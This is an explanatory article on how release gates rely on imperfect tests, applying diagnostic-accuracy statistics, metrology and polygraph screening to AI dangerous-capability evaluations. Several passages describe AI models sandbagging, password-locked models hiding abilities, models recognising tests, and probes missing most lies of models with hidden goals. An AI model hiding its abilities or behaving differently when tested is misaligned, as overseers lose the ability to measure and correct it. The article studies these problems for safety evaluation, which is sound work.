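# Release Decisions Based on Imperfect Tests and Divided Experts

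## What a release gate is and how it can err

A release gate is a point at which a product may go forward only if stated evidence meets a stated criterion. A manufacturer inspects voltmeters before shipping them, a drug company has to satisfy a regulator before selling a medicine, and the companies that build the largest AI models test new ones for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. In each case, the decision depends on a fact about the product that nobody can observe directly, so it relies on a test that is sometimes wrong. The gate can therefore release a product that should have been held back, or hold back one that should have been released. With a given test, a stricter pass mark reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

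Drug and device regulators, above all the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decide whether a medicine or diagnostic test may go on sale. Measurement standards bodies, such as the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), publish the rules by which laboratories and inspectors allow for measurement error. Courts decide whether a jury may hear the result of a forensic or scientific test. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test their own models and mostly decide for themselves whether to release them. AI evaluators test other organizations' models. Two of them, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that sometimes work together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one joint report, plots one model's success at hacking tasks with a 95% confidence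 interval around each score.

### The parts of a gate

Metrology, the science of measurement, has the clearest vocabulary for describing the parts of a release gate. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide for laboratories, inspectors and regulators by a joint committee of international organisations, divides an inspection into three operations: measure the property of interest, compare the result with the requirement, and decide what to do next. One of its examples is a sample of industrial waste water that must contain no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre.

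The property that matters here is the true concentration of mercury, which nobody can observe directly. A laboratory test estimates it and gives a reading. The pass mark is the highest reading at which the sample still passes. It need not equal the legal limit, because the limit applies to the true concentration and the pass mark to the reading, and an inspector may want a margin between them. The decision rule is a documented statement of how the inspector will account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting the sample. The rule may also allow another outcome, such as measuring again. Finally, someone has to make the decision and be accountable for it.

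The guide shows how to calculate the probability of each kind of error for any pass mark, but not which pass mark to choose. The committee treated that choice as a business or policy decision that depends on what happens when a bad item gets through, and left the general treatment of such decisions outside the guide's scope.

An AI developer's gate has the same parts, but they are much vaguer. The property might be whether a model could help people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, which has no unit of measurement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that developers use stand-ins, such as questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and compare the scores with those of human experts. If a novice working with the model still does far worse than a PhD-level expert, developers can take this as evidence that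 an important barrier to misuse remains. This inference assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level, whereas a mercury reading needs no such assumption. The decider also differs, because an AI company typically chooses the test, sets its own threshold and rules on the result. For this reason, the Forum recommends separating the staff who assess a model from the staff who develop it.

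### Truth against verdict

A gate with two possible verdicts has four possible outcomes. To count them, one has to apply both the test and a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth, to the same cases. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition the test is supposed to detect. The table below keeps FDA's counts but treats the people as products and the condition as a hazard, and assumes that the gate holds back every product the test flags.

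| | Truly hazardous | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags a hazard: hold back | 44 (valid rejection) | 1 (false rejection) | 45 |
| Test finds no hazard: release | 7 (false acceptance) | 168 (valid acceptance) | 175 |
| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly hazardous cases that the test flags, here 44 out of 51, or 86.3%. Specificity is the share of truly harmless cases that it clears, here 168 out of 169, or 99.4%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly hazardous, here 51 out of 220, or 23.2%. False acceptance means releasing a product that should have been held back, and false rejection means holding back one that should have been released.

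Evaluating a test requires both its sensitivity and its specificity, because a single accuracy figure can hide a high rate of one kind of error. The test in the table is correct in 212 of 220 cases (96.4%), but it misses about one hazardous product in seven. Clearing every product without testing would be correct in 77% of the same cases. FDA also notes that a test that flags 30% of hazardous cases and 30% of harmless ones provides no information about the hazard, however carefully the laboratory runs it.

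Metrologists call the probability of false acceptance the consumer's risk and the probability of false rejection the producer's risk. OIML explains that each is named for the party the error often harms. The consumer relies on a faulty item that passed its test, while the producer cannot sell a sound item that failed. The names fit AI models less well. When an attacker uses a model to break into a company's network, the harmed company may never have bought or used the model.

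"The probability of false acceptance" also needs a denominator, and people use at least three. Of the 51 hazardous products, 13.7% were released. Of all 220 products, 3.2% were hazardous and released. Of the 175 released products, 4.0% were hazardous. OIML's own guide is not quite consistent. Its glossary defines consumer's risk as the chance that a non-conforming item will pass, while its later calculations use the chance that a randomly chosen item is non-conforming and also passes. The difference matters because only the 13.7% describes the test more or less on its own. The 3.2% and the 4.0% also depend on how many of the products tested are hazardous. (The 4.0% is 100% minus the predictive value of a clean verdict, which is the probability that such a verdict is right.) A maker whose products are nearly all harmless can therefore report very few false acceptances even with a poor test.

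### What "positive" means

In a hazard test, a positive result means that the tester found the hazard, which counts against release, so a false positive leads to a false rejection. In a drug trial, a positive result means that the drug appears to work, which counts in favour of release, so a false positive leads to a false acceptance. Factory inspection uses the term as drug trials do, and OIML gives "false positive" as another name for false acceptance.

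A single agency can use "positive" in both senses. In its guidance on diagnostic tests, FDA calls a result positive when it indicates the condition being tested for. In its guidance on trials with several endpoints (the outcomes used to judge a drug), a false positive is the conclusion that a drug is beneficial when it is not. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, FDA described the widely accepted standard as keeping the chance of that error below 2.5%, or 1 in 40. Statisticians call it a Type I error, a term FDA kept in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). Keeping false positives below 2.5% in drug trials protects patients from medicines that do not work, but doing the same with a hazard test would mainly protect manufacturers. From here on, "positive" means that a test found a hazard, except where the subject is a drug trial.

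### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Evaluators cannot let the harm happen in order to measure it, so they use substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common designs. Developers may compare a new model's scores with those of an older model they already judged safe, or test for one skill that experts believe would-be attackers lack. They may also simulate a large part of an attack from beginning to end, which costs the most and most closely resembles a real attack.

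In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview with a simulated attack on a mock company network called "The Last Ones". The full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the evaluators expected scores to improve with a larger budget. Setting this budget is part of elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability.

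From this, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for triggering security alerts. AISI's result was evidence that a release gate could use, but it was not a gate, because the count of 3 in 10 had no pass mark and AISI does not decide whether Anthropic releases a model.

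### Where the doubt comes from

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. By the method FDA used for the confidence intervals in its own example, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to about 60%. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a month later a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a range from about 31% to about 83%. The ranges overlap so much that these counts alone cannot show that the newer version was better. AISI did have other evidence that it was, because the newer version also completed a second simulated network that the older one had failed to complete. The uncertainty in these ranges comes from random error, which shrinks as testers make more attempts.

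More attempts do not help when a test measures the wrong thing. The second network, "Cooling Tower", was meant to test attacks on industrial control systems. The older version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned that its failure did not necessarily show any weakness at industrial attacks. A low score can also mean that a model refused the task or deliberately underperformed ("sandbagging"). Neither happens with blood samples, and medicine's methods for checking its tests were not designed with either in mind.

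A newer AISI test has almost no random error but a lot of systematic error. It simulates a research company, "Zero Energy", with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, though AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply that the model's true success rate on this network is above roughly 75%.

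But this network was easier to break into than it should have been. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines. AISI had also switched off one of the standard Windows protections for technical reasons, and no human team was watching for intruders. Other choices held the models back, since better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could have made them more effective. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems fair as a statement about the models' general skill. It is harder to defend for the network as AISI meant to build it, because nobody knows how often the models would have succeeded without the mistake.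 Repeating the test would not have settled this, because every run would have included the same mistake. FDA makes the same distinction for medical tests, where enlarging a study reduces random uncertainty but not bias.

Even with a sound test and plenty of data, qualified people can disagree about what a result means. Some observers saw a leap in hacking ability in Mythos Preview's scores, while others saw a model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that much of the disagreement arose because people were not discussing the same thing. Some were citing an early version of the model, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were nearly saturated, meaning the best models were close to the maximum score, so they could not distinguish strong models from very strong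 ones. Finding a flaw in software is also a different skill from exploiting it. On exploitation, Epoch put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months.

These clarifications did not settle the disagreement about how well the model finds flaws. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to it, reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. The lead maintainer of curl, a very widely used and heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from it, and saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so the increase in reports might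 reflect spending as much as the model's skill. Separating the two would require running older models on the same code with the same budget.

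## How a test's error rates are measured when the truth is uncertain

Calculating the 86.3% sensitivity and 99.4% specificity in FDA's example requires already knowing which 51 of the 220 people have the condition. Medical statisticians have worked for decades on what to do when that knowledge is incomplete or wrong. The problem is harder for AI evaluators, because they can rarely be certain that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability.

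### How an accuracy study works

An accuracy study runs a test on cases whose true state researchers can establish by another method, called the reference standard. The researchers define the condition, choose cases that represent the population the test is for, and apply both the test and the reference standard to each case. Whoever interprets one result should not know the other, because knowing it could push a borderline reading towards agreement. The researchers then count true and false positives and negatives to calculate sensitivity and specificity. Forensic scientists run similar "black-box" studies on human examiners.

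Some test results are unclear, and dropping them biases the estimate. Suppose a test flags 40 of 51 hazardous cases, clears 7 and gives no clear answer on 4. Without the unclear cases, the sensitivity is 85%. It is 78% if they count as misses and 86% if they count as detections. The FDA advises against discarding unclear results and suggests reporting the sensitivity with them counted each way.

Only hazardous cases provide information about sensitivity, so adding harmless ones does not narrow its confidence interval. In FDA's example, the interval for sensitivity is 74.3% to 93.2%, based on 51 people with the condition, while the interval for specificity is 96.7% to 99.9%, based on 169 people without it. The table below applies the same method to other numbers of known hazardous cases.

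| Known hazardous cases | Flagged by the test | Estimated sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 30 | 27 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 89% to 100% |

If a test detects 18 of 20 hazards, its true miss rate could be anything from about 3% to 30%. Even a test that detects all 20 could have a true miss rate of nearly one in six.

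### Easy cases and unchecked cases

These intervals allow for chance but not for a poor choice of cases. Suppose a test catches 98% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. Researchers who recruit only severely ill patients will report a sensitivity of about 98%, but in a clinic where half the cases are mild, the test will catch 79% of cases. FDA's example of this problem, called spectrum bias, is a study that includes very healthy and severely ill people but leaves out those in between, who are usually the hardest to diagnose.

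Verification bias arises when researchers apply the reference standard mainly to the cases the test flagged, often because the reference is expensive or invasive. If they follow up none of the cleared cases, they find no misses, and the test seems to catch everything. Following up only some of the cleared cases still tends to overstate sensitivity unless the researchers correct for the rest. Suppose that, in the 220-person example, they check all 45 flagged people and confirm 44 cases, then check 25 of the 175 cleared people and find one missed case. Among the people checked, the test caught 44 of 45 cases, a sensitivity of 98%. But one miss in 25 implies about seven in 175, which lowers the estimate to 44 out of 51, or 86%. This correction requires the researchers to have picked the 25 at random, and it is imprecise because it relies on a single observed miss.

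### When the reference standard is wrong

An error in the reference standard can make a perfect test look poor. In *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) describe 200 people, half of whom have a disease, and a reference standard that raises no false alarms but misses 20 of the 100 diseased people. The new test in their example is slightly imperfect, but suppose it were perfect and flagged all 100 diseased people and no one else. Researchers would count the 20 people the reference missed as false alarms by the new test. Its apparent specificity would be 83% (100 of the 120 people the reference classifies as healthy), and the apparent base rate would be 40% instead of 50%.

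When the reference standard raises false alarms, even a perfect test appears to miss hazards, and the distortion grows as the hazard becomes rarer. For example, in a sample of 20 hazardous products and 1,000 harmless ones, a reference that finds every hazard but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless products would label 30 products hazardous. A perfect test would flag only the 20 that are hazardous, so its apparent sensitivity would be 67% instead of 100%.

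Melioidosis is a life-threatening bacterial infection found in Southeast Asia and northern Australia. Its reference standard is culture, growing the bacterium from a patient's sample. A positive culture is close to proof of infection, because healthy people do not normally carry the bacterium, but culture can miss infections. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* (Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues, 2010) reanalysed results from 320 patients in Thailand, 119 of whom had positive cultures. Judged against culture, one antibody test had a specificity of only 73%. A statistical model that allowed for errors in culture put the antibody test's specificity at 98% and culture's own sensitivity at about 60%. According to Lim and colleagues, the antibody test had been wrongly discarded because of the lower specificity figure.

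The researchers also checked the model against the patients' later medical histories. Among those with negative cultures, 34 probably had melioidosis, nearly all because scans showed typical abscesses in the liver or spleen, and another 83 possibly had it. The true share of infected patients was therefore between 48% and 74%. The model's estimate of 62% is within this wide range, and the 37% found by culture is below it.

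### Composite references, expert panels and retesting

One remedy is a composite reference, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. Suppose two tests each catch 80% of hazards and clear 95% of harmless cases, and their errors are independent. Calling a case hazardous when either test flags it raises sensitivity to 96% but lowers specificity to about 90%. Requiring both flags raises specificity to 99.75% but lowers sensitivity to 64%. Each rule reduces one kind of error in the reference but increases the other. The FDA warns against including the new test in the composite, because the test would then be compared partly with itself.

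Expert panels can write the criteria for a reference standard. The FDA recommends that they do so independently of the new test's results, ideally before anyone collects a specimen. This avoids circular reasoning, but the experts can still be wrong. Lim and colleagues reanalysed a study in which three radiologists assessed 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs. With the first radiologist as the reference, the other two appeared to find 52.3% and 60.2% of cases. Using a model that treated all three as fallible, Lim and colleagues estimated that the first radiologist found 75.1% of cases and the other two found 63.1% and 73.5%.

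Researchers sometimes compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, apply a better test only where the two disagree, and use its results to correct the older test's. In FDA's example, the new and old tests disagreed on 9 of the 220 people, and the reference standard matched the new test in 8 of those cases. After the correction, the new test agrees with the corrected results for 219 of the 220 people. But both tests were wrong about seven people who were not rechecked, including six who had the condition and tested negative on both. The new test's sensitivity therefore appears to be 98%, but its true sensitivity is 86%.

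FDA points out that rechecking only the cases on which the tests disagreed would improve the apparent agreement even if the recheck were a coin flip, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse. A valid study also has to recheck some of the cases on which the tests agreed. If no reference standard exists and nobody can construct one, FDA asks manufacturers to report how often the tests agree and not to call the result sensitivity or specificity.

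### Latent class models

Latent class models do without a reference standard. They treat the true state of each case as unknown, or "latent", and infer every test's error rates from how often the tests agree. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed how to do this with two tests and two populations that have different base rates. If *p* is the base rate in one population, and *Se* and *Sp* are each test's sensitivity and specificity, then the share of people flagged by both tests is

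*p* × *Se*₁ × *Se*₂ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*₁) × (1 − *Sp*₂).

The first term covers people who have the condition and test positive on both tests, and the second covers people who test positive on both without having it. Similar formulas give the other combinations of results. Each population provides three independent proportions, so two populations provide six, just enough to solve for two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates.

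Lim and colleagues applied this method to the results of two tuberculosis tests, Mantoux and Tine, given to 555 people in a US school district and 1,322 people at a sanatorium. They estimated base rates of 2.8% in the school district and 71.6% at the sanatorium. They estimated the Tine test's specificity at 98.3%, compared with 95.1% when the Mantoux test served as the reference.

The formula multiplies the two sensitivities because it assumes that the tests err independently, which means that among people who have the condition, a miss by one test does not make a miss by the other more likely. The method also assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations. This is doubtful here, since sanatorium patients probably had more advanced disease than people in a school district. All six equations are needed to solve for the six unknowns, so no data are left to check either assumption.

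Suppose two tests detect the same 80% of hazardous cases, miss the same 20% and raise no false alarms. Because they agree on every case, a latent class model that assumes the tests err independently fits the data perfectly. It gives both tests a sensitivity of 100% because it counts the hazards they missed as harmless. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the formulas for three tests and concludes that the estimates have no basis when independence fails.

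Using more tests makes it possible to check the assumption that they err independently. The melioidosis study had five, which gave 32 possible combinations of results. Under that assumption, about 49 patients should have been positive on all five, but 69 were. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues therefore adopted a model in which the results of the four antibody tests could be correlated among infected patients, and it fitted much better. The estimate of culture's sensitivity changed only from 60.9% to 60.2%. But FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well yet give very different error rates, and recommends reporting results for several of them.

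### Planted abilities in AI models

For a dangerous-capability evaluation, each case is a model, and the condition is an ability such as breaking into a defended network. An accuracy study would need some models that certainly have the ability and others that certainly lack it, which is harder to show. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about evaluations he had helped to develop at Anthropic, argued that a few examples cannot convincingly show that a model is unable to do something. Much as with a bacterial culture, a model's success is therefore close to proof that it has the ability, but its failure leaves the question open.

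Researchers can create known positives by training a model to hide an ability it has. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did this in a blinded exercise. One team prepared five models and "password-locked" two of them, so that they performed worse unless their input contained a particular trigger. The trigger served as the reference standard. A model counted as hiding an ability only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the trigger than without it. A second team then tried to find the locked models without knowing the triggers or how the first team had trained the models.

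One locked model, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its trigger was the indentation in its tool descriptions. Two of the harmless models had odd habits meant to mislead the testers, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third harmless model was a small model padded to look larger.

In the first round, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Of the five models, they classified only Oak correctly, as harmful. They suspected all three harmless models and declared Cedar, the other harmful one, the only model fit to deploy. The probes had flagged Cedar, but the testers did not trust them enough to act on the result.

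In the second round, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two of the five correctly. They caught Cedar, because training it on one correct worked example brought back its hidden ability, and they cleared one of the harmless models. But they now missed Oak, because they ran out of time to try the same training on the hacking challenges. Later analysis showed that the training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

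The testers therefore caught one of the two locked models in each round. One detection in two is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 9% to 91%, and Taylor and colleagues declined to estimate a detection rate from so few models. An earlier practice round also showed that the results depend heavily on the choice of cases. In that round, the locked models were cruder and the harmless ones had no misleading habits. The testers caught one of the two locked models, had moderate suspicions about the other, and raised no false alarms.

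Planted abilities may not represent natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a password-locked model might reveal its ability more easily than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. But a model that reasons about its strategy before answering could be easier to catch, because testers may be able to read that reasoning.

Clinical psychologists have a test for patients who fake poor results. On multiple-choice questions, someone who knows nothing should do about as well as chance, so a score well below chance suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform, but the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The method would also miss a model like Cedar, which gave answers that a weaker model might plausibly give.

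### Weaker and stronger elicitation

Evaluators can also compare a test with a more thorough version of itself, which requires no planted ability. If a model fails with simple prompts but succeeds with better tools or more time, the simpler test missed an ability. The more thorough test serves as the reference standard, but even the most thorough test anyone has tried can miss an ability, so the comparison will tend to underestimate how much the simpler test misses.

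Stronger elicitation can also teach a model something new. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on one worked example raised a harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points. It also brought most models close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could replay the game it had seen. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing possible underperformance, but warn that it is prone to false alarms when used to detect underperformance. The false alarms may matter less for a release decision, because if a user could get the same improvement from one example, the ability is available whether or not the model was hiding it.

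Even a written test that draws out a model's full ability may not show what a user could do in a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which novices with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. However, a separate laboratory trial found no significant effect on completing the work.

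### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that the model rated a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 89% of the time.

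Li and colleagues corrected for two sources of error in the measurement itself. A fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model. The results also depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts, because every judge found those from one Claude model the most natural.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models with publicly available weights and found that 24 could recognise tests better than chance. Presenting harmful requests as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. But measures of recognition, behaviour and control were mostly unrelated, and only 1 of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. Evaluators therefore cannot use how easily models recognise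 a test to estimate how many hazards it misses.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model that had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Such a case should stay in the count, like the unclear readings in a medical study, because dropping it would make the evaluation look more dependable than it was.

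A test can miss a change in a model even when there are no signs that the model has recognised the test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested two small models for changes in behaviour such as accepting harmful requests. He first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, to confirm that the method found no difference. He then trained the models on medical advice, varying the harmful share from none to all of it. When one model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal even when 75% of the training advice was harmful, and the change became visible only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Kaplan found no sign that the model masked the change because it recognised the test, though he could not rule this out.

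### Faulty test items

Many AI evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring. The stored answer or scoring program acts as the reference standard, and it can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, scores a model's code by running test cases on it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that at least 59.4% of them had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

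These flaws lower scores, so in a dangerous-capability evaluation they could hide a hazard. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores, but the two errors may not cancel out. The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed. Auditing failures is also a poor way to find test cases that accept wrong solutions, just as following up only flagged patients cannot reveal the ones a medical test missed.

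FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also contained errors. In June 2026 its maintainer, Epoch AI, released a corrected version (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*) that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The correction reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43, so scores from before and after it are not directly comparable.

### Published error rates

No developer or evaluator appears to have published a sensitivity or specificity for a dangerous-capability evaluation used to decide whether to release a model. Researchers have published such figures for tools that detect deception in models with planted behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models trained to have hidden goals, one of which deliberately did badly at mathematics. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of truthful answers (a specificity of 98%), the probes detected 5% of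 that model's lies. A separate tool for interpreting a model's internal activity detected 18 of that model's 282 lies (6%), and between 13% and 99% of the lies told by the other seven.

The 95% interval for the 6%, about 4% to 10%, makes it look more precise than it is, because FDA's formulas assume one sample per patient and all 282 lies came from one model. For predicting how well the tool would work on a new model, the relevant sample is the eight models, and their results ranged too widely, from 6% to 99%, for a developer to predict much from them. The test conditions also made a large difference. When the researchers put an example of the mathematics model's hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the probes separated its lies from truthful answers better, scoring 93% instead of 63% on a scale where 50% is guesswork.

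## How base rates and costs turn a test result into a decision

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test performs on cases whose true state is already known. Someone deciding whether to release a product knows the test result and needs to know how likely the product is to be hazardous. Estimating that likelihood requires a base rate. To make the decision, they must also judge how bad it would be to release a hazardous product compared with holding back a safe one.

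### From error rates to predictive value

Let *p* be the base rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Of all the products tested, a share *p* × *Se* are hazardous and flagged, and a share (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) are harmless and flagged. The predictive value of a flag is the hazardous part of everything flagged:

P(hazard, given a flag) = *p* × *Se* / [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)]

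The same counting gives the risk that remains after a clean result:

P(hazard, given a clean result) = *p* × (1 − *Se*) / [*p* × (1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*) × *Sp*]

Both formulas are cases of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. In the FDA's example of 220 people, the first formula gives 97.8% and the second gives 4.0%.

The theorem is easier to use with odds, which are the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Dividing the hazardous flagged share by the harmless flagged share gives

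odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a hazardous product gives a particular result, divided by the probability that a harmless one does. For a flag it is *Se* / (1 − *Sp*), and for a clean result it is (1 − *Se*) / *Sp*. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds that the product is hazardous.

In FDA's example, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 146, which is strong evidence. But if the same test were used where only 1 case in 1,000 had the condition, a flag would raise the odds from 1:999 to about 146:999, a probability of roughly 13%. About seven flags in eight would be false alarms.

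### Screening for spies

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood flow and similar responses during questioning, and an examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. US courts generally exclude the results, but security agencies use polygraphs to screen staff. The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, commissioned a scientific review of the practice. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the resulting report, worked out what an imperfect test can do when almost everyone who takes it is innocent.

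The review rated tests by an accuracy index. Examiners flag anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The index is the area under a curve that plots the share of liars flagged against the share of truthful people flagged at every possible threshold. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The index describes the test as a whole, and choosing a threshold is a policy decision. The Council calculated that with an index of 0.80, a "friendly" threshold would flag 50% of liars and 12% of truthful people, while a "suspicious" one would flag 88% of liars and 50% of truthful people.

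Suppose 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators and the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, which the Council thought highly unlikely in the field. A threshold that catches 16 of the 20 violators also flags about 1,600 of the 9,980 innocent employees. The false positive index, the number of false alarms per violator caught, is therefore about 100. The predictive value of a flag is 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%, and the polygraph result doesn't show which of the flagged employees are violators.

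The table shows how the false positive index changes with the base rate, the accuracy index and the threshold. Its figures come from *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the review published by the National Academies Press.

| Base rate | Accuracy 0.90, catches 20% | Accuracy 0.90, catches 80% | Accuracy 0.60, catches 20% | Accuracy 0.60, catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
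| 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.18 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.0 | 21 | 37 | 73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 208 | 370 | 741 |

Within any row, the worst combination of accuracy and threshold produces about 37 times as many false alarms per violator as the best. Within any column, moving from a base rate of 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies false alarms per violator by about 1,000. In odds form, the false positive index equals the odds against guilt divided by the likelihood ratio of a flag. The base rate has the larger effect because the odds against guilt rise from 1 to 999, while the likelihood ratios in the table range only from about 1.4 to 50.

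The base rate therefore matters most for tests of roughly this quality. If a test had a likelihood ratio of 10,000, most positive results would be correct even at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but no known method of detecting lies comes close to that ratio. To calculate these figures, the Council also assumed for simplicity that liars' and truthful people's scores follow bell curves of equal width. It warned against taking the numbers literally, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold under any credible alternative model.

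The probability that a flagged person is guilty depends on the base rate. With an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of all liars, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. If police test suspects who each have a 50% chance of being guilty, a flagged suspect has an 81% chance of being guilty. If an agency uses the same test to screen staff, and 1 in 1,000 is a spy, a flagged employee has a 0.4% chance of being a spy.

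This comparison favors screening because it assumes the test is equally accurate in both settings. Police can ask about a specific crime, but a screening examiner has to ask general questions, which two people with the same minor lapse may interpret differently. A trained spy may also know how to manipulate the responses the machine records. The Council plotted 52 sets of laboratory results alongside curves with indices of 0.81 and 0.91, but it judged that laboratory studies overstate how accurate the test is in practice.

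Several agencies avoided mass false alarms by using "friendly" thresholds, which few people fail. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people (3%) showed significant reactions or disclosed substantive information in counterintelligence examinations. If nearly all of them were false alarms and the accuracy index is 0.80, such a programme catches about 25% of serious violators. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.97, or about 0.77. It lowers the probability that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,300, so the agency learns very little from it.

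A leak investigation falls between the two settings. According to *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, a commentary by a former CIA officer in Hindustan Times, investigators gave polygraph tests in August 2026 to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which serves the most senior US military officers, to find out who had disclosed information about the Iran war. If one of the 50 was responsible, a person flagged by the test with the 4.3 likelihood ratio would have about an 8% chance of being guilty. If five were responsible, the chance would be about a third.

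### The cost of each error

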